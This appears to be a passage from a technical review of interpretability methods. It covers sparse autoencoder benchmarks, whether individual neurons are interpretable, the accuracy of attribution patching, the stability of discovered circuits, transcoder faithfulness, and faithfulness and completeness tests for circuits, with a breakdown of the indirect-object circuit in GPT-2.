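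Korznikov and colleagues go too far when they suggest that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. They infer this from partly frozen TopK SAEs, which also scored close to trained ones on real activations. But if the scores can't detect recovery, they would be close whether or not TopK had recovered the real features. TopK also came out ahead when the team ran the same four architectures on SynthSAEBench, which has a more complicated structure.

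### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench is a larger synthetic test that imitates more of what researchers believe about real features. The standard version has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Trees, 128 in total, contain 10,880 of the features. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be active together, as with "dog" and "bird". Some features also tend to occur together, and a few are far more common than the rest. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer entries than the model has features.

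They score recovery in two ways. The first pairs entries with true features one to one, so that a single entry can't count for several features, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs:

MCC = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ |wⱼ · fᵢ|

where wⱼ and fᵢ are the entry and the feature in a pair, both of length 1. The other score checks whether an entry is active at the right times. Precision (P) is the share of an entry's activations that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the feature's occurrences that the entry catches. They combine as

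F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The "dog" entry that ignores golden retrievers would do well on MCC but lose recall.

The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 of only about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was in the activations.

Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction would have been misleading. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose entries one at a time and subtract each from what remains, had the best explained variance but poor recovery. Recovery was best in Matryoshka SAEs, despite their poor explained variance. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while both of its recovery scores fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

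How far this result applies to real models depends on how closely they resemble the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a best case because every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume. They argue that an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. This is plausible but not certain, because the benchmark may be harder than a real model in other ways. They estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If a real model of that size has far fewer features, they may be easier to separate than the benchmark's.

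They acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, and that real networks may have structure nobody has thought to include. They defend the benchmark by noting that it reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs for language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well on probing but poorly on reconstruction. That is useful evidence, but researchers found many of those patterns using the same indirect scores that the benchmark is supposed to help them check.

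### An audit of the standard scores

Most of those scores come from SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests. Chanin audited six of its evaluations, starting with how much a score changes between runs on the same SAE with different random seeds. From five runs with standard deviation s, Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

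| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one entry, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one entry, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 entries | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 entries | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of probing. Their gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen SAEs would be within the noise if they had compared two single runs, but they averaged over three runs.

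The last two scores in the table did worst in the audit. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example from data in which every doctor is male. The researcher ablates the entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation, the researcher ablates the entries most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the classifiers for other categories still work. With 500 entries ablated, both scores fell as SAE training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

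A falling score is not conclusive, because training improves reconstruction but might make the features worse. Chanin avoids this problem by using SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known and can be used to build a perfect dictionary. Spurious correlation removal gave this dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 entries. With 500 entries, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with recovery of the true features (MCC). Targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting, had about zero correlation with MCC.

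Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for most tasks involving features the SAE had room to learn. But it can't distinguish between SAEs once they are fairly good. In one version of the test, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 while their true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Label prediction and causal editing, two of the scores closest to what interpretability researchers care about, still have no check against known features. Chanin could not run one because synthetic features have no meaning in language and there is no language model to edit.

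Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that differ only slightly. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best for each random start, so a comparison based on one training run per variant would mostly reflect chance.

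### Using neurons instead

Because learned dictionaries are hard to check, some researchers have gone back to studying neurons. A neuron is certainly part of the model, and working with neurons leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers had moved away from them because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs and neuron circuits seemed too large.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes the claim about size. Its main test is subject–verb agreement, where a model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons' values before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them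 had nearly the same effect as ablating every neuron.

On the Dallas question, the same method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The resemblance is weak evidence by itself because the researchers already knew what the earlier graph looked like, but their interventions are stronger evidence. Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

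Neuron circuits can be as small and as faithful as SAE circuits, at least on a simple grammar task. This doesn't show that neurons are the correct units, since very different circuits can get the same faithfulness score.

Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues more broadly that the field misread the evidence. In a well-known early example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata blames most of InceptionV1's messy neurons on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. In versions retrained with newer architectural improvements,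 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as a single function that has branched out. That is reasonable in this case, but people can often find some connection between two topics after the fact. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

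A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of this difficulty by testing whether descriptions of neurons predict what activates them. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

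The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy comparison, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. Korznikov and colleagues' results also call for caution, because partly random dictionaries got high label scores too. The descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, because the model depends on them most, but a small average increase in error could hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

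Some neurons look less like a mix of unrelated concepts when researchers examine what they add to the model's output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

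### Objections to the neuron results

*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. A blog post by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects more specifically that Goodfire's conclusions depend on which texts it tested. People want interpretability partly to anticipate strange behaviour, so the post suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

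The most detailed criticism, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's claim that a model relies on a minority of its neurons at any moment. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models that aren't mixture-of-experts.

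inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's measurement left out one expert that is active for every token. With that expert counted, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, and not the 7.8% that the original figure implies. Ranking all of the active neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%.

Most neurons may still have one main job, a claim inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but these counts limit what that claim would achieve. Two hundred neurons may be enough to explain why a model produced "are" rather than "is", but preserving everything the largest Gemma 3 model computes for one token takes over a thousand times as many. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use far fewer features per token, but their replacement model only roughly reproduces the original's outputs, so these features are easier to read partly because they leave so much out.

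*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit for even a single behaviour has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Researchers therefore have to group the neurons, and the model does not define these groups, just as it does not define the dictionary entries of an SAE.

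## How accurate and stable attributions are

Attribution is easier to check than feature extraction or labelling. An attribution of −2 for a neuron predicts that the output will fall by 2 if a researcher replaces the neuron's value with a specified value. The researcher can make that replacement in the real model and measure the change. Dictionary entries have no equally direct test, because nobody knows the true features.

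Measuring the effect of every connection in a model directly takes too much computation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, a model that is tiny by current standards. Testing each one on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Researchers therefore estimate most effects and measure only a few.

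Even an exact measurement depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron with activation a affects the output through max(0, a − 1), and a is currently 2. Replacing a with 0 lowers the output by 1, replacing it with 1.5 lowers it by 0.5, and replacing it with 3 raises it by 1. All three results are correct, but each measures the effect of a different change. Researchers usually take the replacement from a matched prompt, such as one with "key" where the original has "keys", so the attribution depends on which prompt they choose.

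### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without carrying it out. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation, and let δ be the difference between the replacement value and the current one. The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Close to a, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ. Subtracting M(a) gives the estimate

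Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which the output changes as a changes. A single backward pass, which developers also use to train models, gives the gradient for every component. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate all 32,491 effects on a prompt.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the current value to the replacement. The function max(0, a − 1) breaks this assumption when a goes from 2 to 0:

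| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | max(0, −1) − max(0, 1) | −1 |
| Gradient at a = 2 | 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| Gradient at a = 0 | 0 × (−2) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 × (−2) | −1 |

The output stops falling once a drops below 1, but the gradient at 2 doesn't reflect that. The gradient at 0 is 0, so a researcher who relied on it would discard a neuron that matters. Integrated gradients use the average gradient along the path. Here the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the result is exact. In practice, researchers average over a handful of points. If they use five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), three have a gradient of 1, and the estimate is −1.2.

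### EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to the connections between components. The score for the connection from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and altered prompts. L is a loss, usually the output measure with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to the input of v.

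EAP gives a connection a score of zero whenever the gradient is zero, however much the activation changes, so it doesn't work with some useful measures. KL divergence, for example, measures how far a patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is at its minimum before any patching, so its gradient there is zero and EAP scores every connection as unimportant.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. They found that five blends were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits built from EAP-IG scores reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as circuits built from EAP scores. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 connections. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the connection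 from the input to the first MLP, which the circuit needs.

EAP-IG sometimes did worse than exact patching, which measures the effects directly. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits built from exact patching scores quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's behaviour, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. On two other tasks, the exact scores had no clear advantage. Scoring each connection separately ignores how connections work together, so even exact scores don't guarantee the best circuit.

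### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Computing all of H would be impractical for a large model, but the formula only uses H multiplied by δ, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

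The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary-and-John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary-and-John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
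| Pythia-410M, Mary-and-John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 pairs of model and task, by between 4% and 92%, with a median of about a quarter. The exception was Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, where the change in activation was so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. Zhang and Wang also report a reduction of 72% to 90% for attention heads, well above the reduction for most pairs in this comparison.

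The five-step version is about as accurate as integrated gradients, so its main advantage is that it needs less compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction.

The factual results are discouraging for tracing questions like the Dallas one. Even the best method left errors of 32% to 64% on the smaller models, and errors were also large on the larger models. Zhang and Wang altered these prompts by replacing a word with a random one, which could cause unusually large changes in activation. But they did the same in a number-comparison task, where the five-step error was only 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the random words probably don't fully explain the errors.

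Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. Earlier fixes had targeted the component itself. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also works as a warning:

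R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M(a) · δ|)

One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary-and-John task, but attribution patching underestimated the effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th. The head's R was 1.32, far above the suggested warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. But the warning gives many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

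A second-order correction can't improve the estimate for max(0, a − 1), because the function's curvature at a = 2 is zero. Splitting the path into five steps improves it to −1.2. SAE and transcoder features have the same kind of sharp threshold, and Zhang and Wang leave its effect on the correction to future work.

### How much circuits vary

An estimate can also be unstable, meaning it changes when researchers repeat the analysis with slightly different data or settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this instability for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the Mary-and-John task, subject–verb agreement and a task about years.

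Exact patching has no estimation error, but on GPT-2 small the effect of a typical connection still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Variation between prompts is not necessarily a problem, because a connection may matter for some sentences and not for others, and averaging removes much of the noise. If the standard deviation equals the average, then the average over 1,000 prompts is uncertain by only about 3%. But when researchers build a circuit by keeping the connections whose average scores are above a cut-off, small changes in the scores can change the circuit, because many connections have similar scores. Averaging also does not reduce systematic error. In the example above, the gradient at 2 gives −2 instead of −1 however many times a researcher repeats the calculation.

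Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the number of connections they share divided by the number in either one. They changed the data in three ways:

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. An overlap of 0.561 means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Circuits for the Llama models varied more than those for GPT-2.

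Resampling had the largest effect of these changes, which is odd because it adds no new prompts. Part of the reason may be that a resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original, so the method has less varied data. The rows are also not fully comparable. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the paraphrasing row leaves out a task on which the circuits they found for one Llama model were wrong about three-quarters of the time.

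Changing the method produced the lowest overlaps. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, switching how scores were estimated or averaged could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086 on the years task and 0.071 on the Mary-and-John task. These figures look worse than they are because the circuits were so small. For example, circuits of 6 and 9 connections with one in common have an overlap of 0.071. The Mary-and-John circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The years task is better evidence, since its circuits disagreed with the full model only about 20% of the time and still differed greatly from one another.

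Méloux and colleagues also found different circuits for GPT-2 depending on how much random noise they added to the prompts' word embeddings. They recommend that researchers repeat the analysis on resampled data, vary the intervention and report how much the circuit changes.

### Whether the variation is noise

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, agree that circuits vary but disagree about which kind is serious. They attribute the variation from resampling largely to a flaw in EAP-IG and think a better method can reduce it.

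EAP-IG blends the prompts evenly, but a neuron's activation may not change evenly along the way. Suppose a falls from 2 to 1 over the first 90% of the blend and from 1 to 0 over the last 10%. The gradient of max(0, a − 1) is then 1 for 90% of the path, so EAP-IG estimates the effect as 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, when the true effect is still −1. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step:

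score = Σₖ ∇M(xₖ) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here xₖ is the k-th blend of the prompts and aₖ is the activation it produces. In the example, this gives 1 × (−1) + 0 × (−1) = −1. Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four models and three tasks, drawing new samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and the two methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

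Paraphrasing is the more serious problem in their account, because the model itself seems to work differently on different wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, but the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit. If a data set mixes two templates, the average can stay similar from one version of the data set to the next even though it describes neither template well.

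Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They have good evidence that circuits depend on the template, but not enough to support this conclusion. Many templates shared a circuit, so a small number of circuits might cover most wordings, and circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. It is still risky to assume that a circuit found on one wording will work the same way on another. In one case, a circuit found to encourage plural verbs on one sentence made the model favour singular verbs on another.

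They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that each would use the same circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything. They also found that a circuit's faithfulness score varies between individual prompts, but they consider this mostly harmless because the score divides by a number that can be close to zero.

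### Exact attributions in an approximate model

Attribution graphs avoid the gradient error by tracing influence in the local replacement model, where one feature's direct contribution to another can be calculated exactly as a product. Error comes instead from differences between that model and the original.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to models that generate images. Before pruning, its attributions also add up exactly to a feature's input, but an error term fills whatever gap the transcoder leaves, so the sum would be exact even with a poor transcoder. Pruning removed about nine-tenths of the connections and raised the average relative error in the sum by about 4 percentage points.

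The share of a graph made up of error terms is therefore more informative. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. An error term affects later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced it, so tracing stops there. In one of their examples, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, and they could not trace what had led to the refusal.

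Two scores measure how much an attribution relies on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features alone. It is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If every node in a three-step chain gets 80% of its input from features, completeness is about 0.8, but only about 0.51 (0.8³) of the influence runs through features all the way.

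| Transcoder with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two designs explain individual steps about equally well, and most of the difference in replacement score comes from path length. Raising each design's per-step score to the power of its path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, both close to the reported replacement scores.

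Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report better figures using *CLT-Forge*, their open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders: a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Ameisen and colleagues used different models, so the figures don't show that the transcoders themselves are better. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable.

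Both tools freeze attention, so neither score covers it. A graph can therefore score well on completeness and still miss the most important step, as with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. It traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but left out how Claude 3.5 Haiku determined that option B, 1945, was right. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists a July 2025 follow-up on tracing attention.

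### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might compute the outputs in a different way from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. It does so with two units per number:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

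A transcoder trained on random lists learned these same units. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this list and produces the whole answer at once, although the original network has no such mechanism. Sparsity training favours the extra feature because it replaces three active features with one, much as it favours merging "dog" with "golden retriever".

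On the repeated list, the original network and the transcoder give nearly the same outputs, but they respond differently when the input changes. Lowering the first number from 1 to 0.9 changes only the first output of the original network. In the transcoder, it weakens the memorised feature, which changes the first three outputs together. Olah therefore tried Jacobian matching, which penalises differences in how the two respond to small changes. This removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off. Olah presents the note as preliminary and expects a perfect match to be the wrong target for a real model, where many features share the same neurons.

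A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many later layers, which shortens paths but also adds to the pressure in training toward a mechanism different from the original model's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other in the per-layer graph, but not in the cross-layer one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if these features do reinforce each other there.

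*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests a transcoder on a small logic network whose mechanism is known. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour. This is a particular concern for multi-step reasoning, where researchers often want to know whether the model used an intermediate step at all. The Dallas graph did include the "Texas" step, so transcoders don't always leave out intermediate steps, but a graph that shows only a direct route is weak evidence that the model has no indirect one.

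### Perturbing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. For pairs of features, they ablated the earlier one and measured the change in the later one. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. Influence scores also predicted how much ablating a feature would change the model's output better than the feature's direct connection to the output or its activation strength did.

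They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the match got worse with every further layer. The direction of the response deteriorated gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate, more so with larger dictionaries. They suspect that the frozen rescaling between layers causes this. A graph therefore shows a feature's effects on the next few layers more reliably than its effects far downstream.

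The tests on individual examples were less exact. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that these features determine the last digit, but the digit it predicted in the second test was wrong.

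Some choices also made the tests easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers, and used the one with the largest effect. They froze attention patterns during the perturbations, so neither the graph nor the test would reveal a feature that mainly affects where the model attends.

To make their image tests harder to pass by chance, Mazur and colleagues ran ten experiments in which people judged pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Features chosen from the graph were better than the target feature alone at overriding the colour the model usually gives an object. They also destroyed the object less often than the same number of features chosen because they were active at the same time. The second comparison shows that the graph's connections add information beyond a list of active features.

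### Whether a graph explains only the substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a philosophical objection to the whole approach. An attribution graph explains the replacement model, and it applies to the original only if the two models are alike in the relevant way. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists studying mice to learn about humans. If researchers judge the likeness by outputs alone, they can't distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

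Šekrst and Geld also give the main reply. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, the original model itself answered "Sacramento". If the graph had misdescribed that model, it would probably not have given the predicted answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that this reduces the problem but say it doesn't remove it, because the changed features still come from the transcoder.

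Their description of the likeness test is somewhat too harsh, since Ameisen and colleagues train the transcoder to match the original model's MLP outputs at every layer. Olah points out that this leaves much less room for a different mechanism than matching only the final answer would, just as two sorting programs that agree after every step are probably the same program. But interventions answer the objection only for the parts of the graph that researchers have tested. The California swap supports the claim that those features represent the state, but it doesn't confirm the hundreds of other connections in the graph, each of which is a separate prediction about the original model.

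## What ablation tests of a circuit measure

Researchers rarely have time to test every connection in a circuit separately, so they usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the circuit's faithfulness. Chen and colleagues' rival circuits showed that even a perfect score doesn't mean a circuit is the only correct one. The meaning of a score also depends on how the researcher runs the test.

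### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual score places the circuit between two reference points, the intact model and a model with everything ablated:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the output measure, M is the intact model, C is the circuit running alone, and ∅ is the fully ablated model. Suppose the intact model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.5, the circuit alone by 3.0, and the ablated model by 0.5. Then F = (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.83. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the intact model on average.

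F can also exceed 1, because some components weaken the model's answer and ablating them strengthens it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 189 attention heads that did better alone than the intact model. A circuit that scores 1.2 matches the model no better than one that scores 0.8.

A high F means that the circuit is sufficient, so it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. The model may still not need it. Suppose a model has two separate paths to the answer "Mary", and either is enough:

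| Test | What still runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only path 1 | Path 1 | Correct |
| Remove path 1 | Path 2 | Correct |
| Remove path 2 | Path 1 | Correct |
| Remove both | Neither | Wrong |

Paths 1 and 2 each get a perfect faithfulness score, yet removing either one on its own changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary. A researcher who tested only by removal would therefore discard both. If the researcher tested only for faithfulness, they would stop after finding one path and miss the other.

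Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, added two criteria to deal with this problem. A circuit is complete if it keeps behaving like the model when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small. If the proposed circuit is path 1 and K is also path 1, the circuit has nothing left but the model still has path 2. The gap is large, so path 1 is incomplete.

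A circuit is minimal if, for each part v, there is a set K of other parts such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. A circuit containing both paths meets this criterion because path 1 becomes essential when path 2 is removed.

Many later papers use "completeness" for a simpler test, in which researchers ablate the circuit and leave everything else running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* puts the result on the same scale as F, so the ideal value is 0. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls a similar measure "kill", with an ideal value of 1.

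In trained models, a circuit can do well on one kind of score and poorly on the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Their average F was 1.01, almost a perfect match. Removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold for 11 of the 16 prompts. For some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests the model had redundant paths.

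### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed their criteria for the Mary-and-John task, formally called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does the task in three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later attention away from "John" (S stands for subject).
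3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which make the name they attend to a less likely output. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit, the circuit produced 87% of the model's preference for "Mary". They left every MLP running, although the model can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer removed. The 87% therefore describes only the attention part of the mechanism.

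Removing all the name movers at once reduced the preference for the right name by only 5%. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, had taken over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether this kind of compensation is repair. It identifies seven heads in this task as counterweights, which already oppose other heads in the intact model. Under either explanation, the 5% drop badly understates what the name movers do in normal operation.

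Testing completeness fully would mean trying every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. When they searched for the worst subsets, the gap rose to as much as 87% of the model's original score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful but did clearly worse on the easier completeness tests, a difference not visible from faithfulness alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that adding eight heads, found without a list of the known backups, restored the response to ablation that a circuit had been missing.

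### How the ablation changes the score

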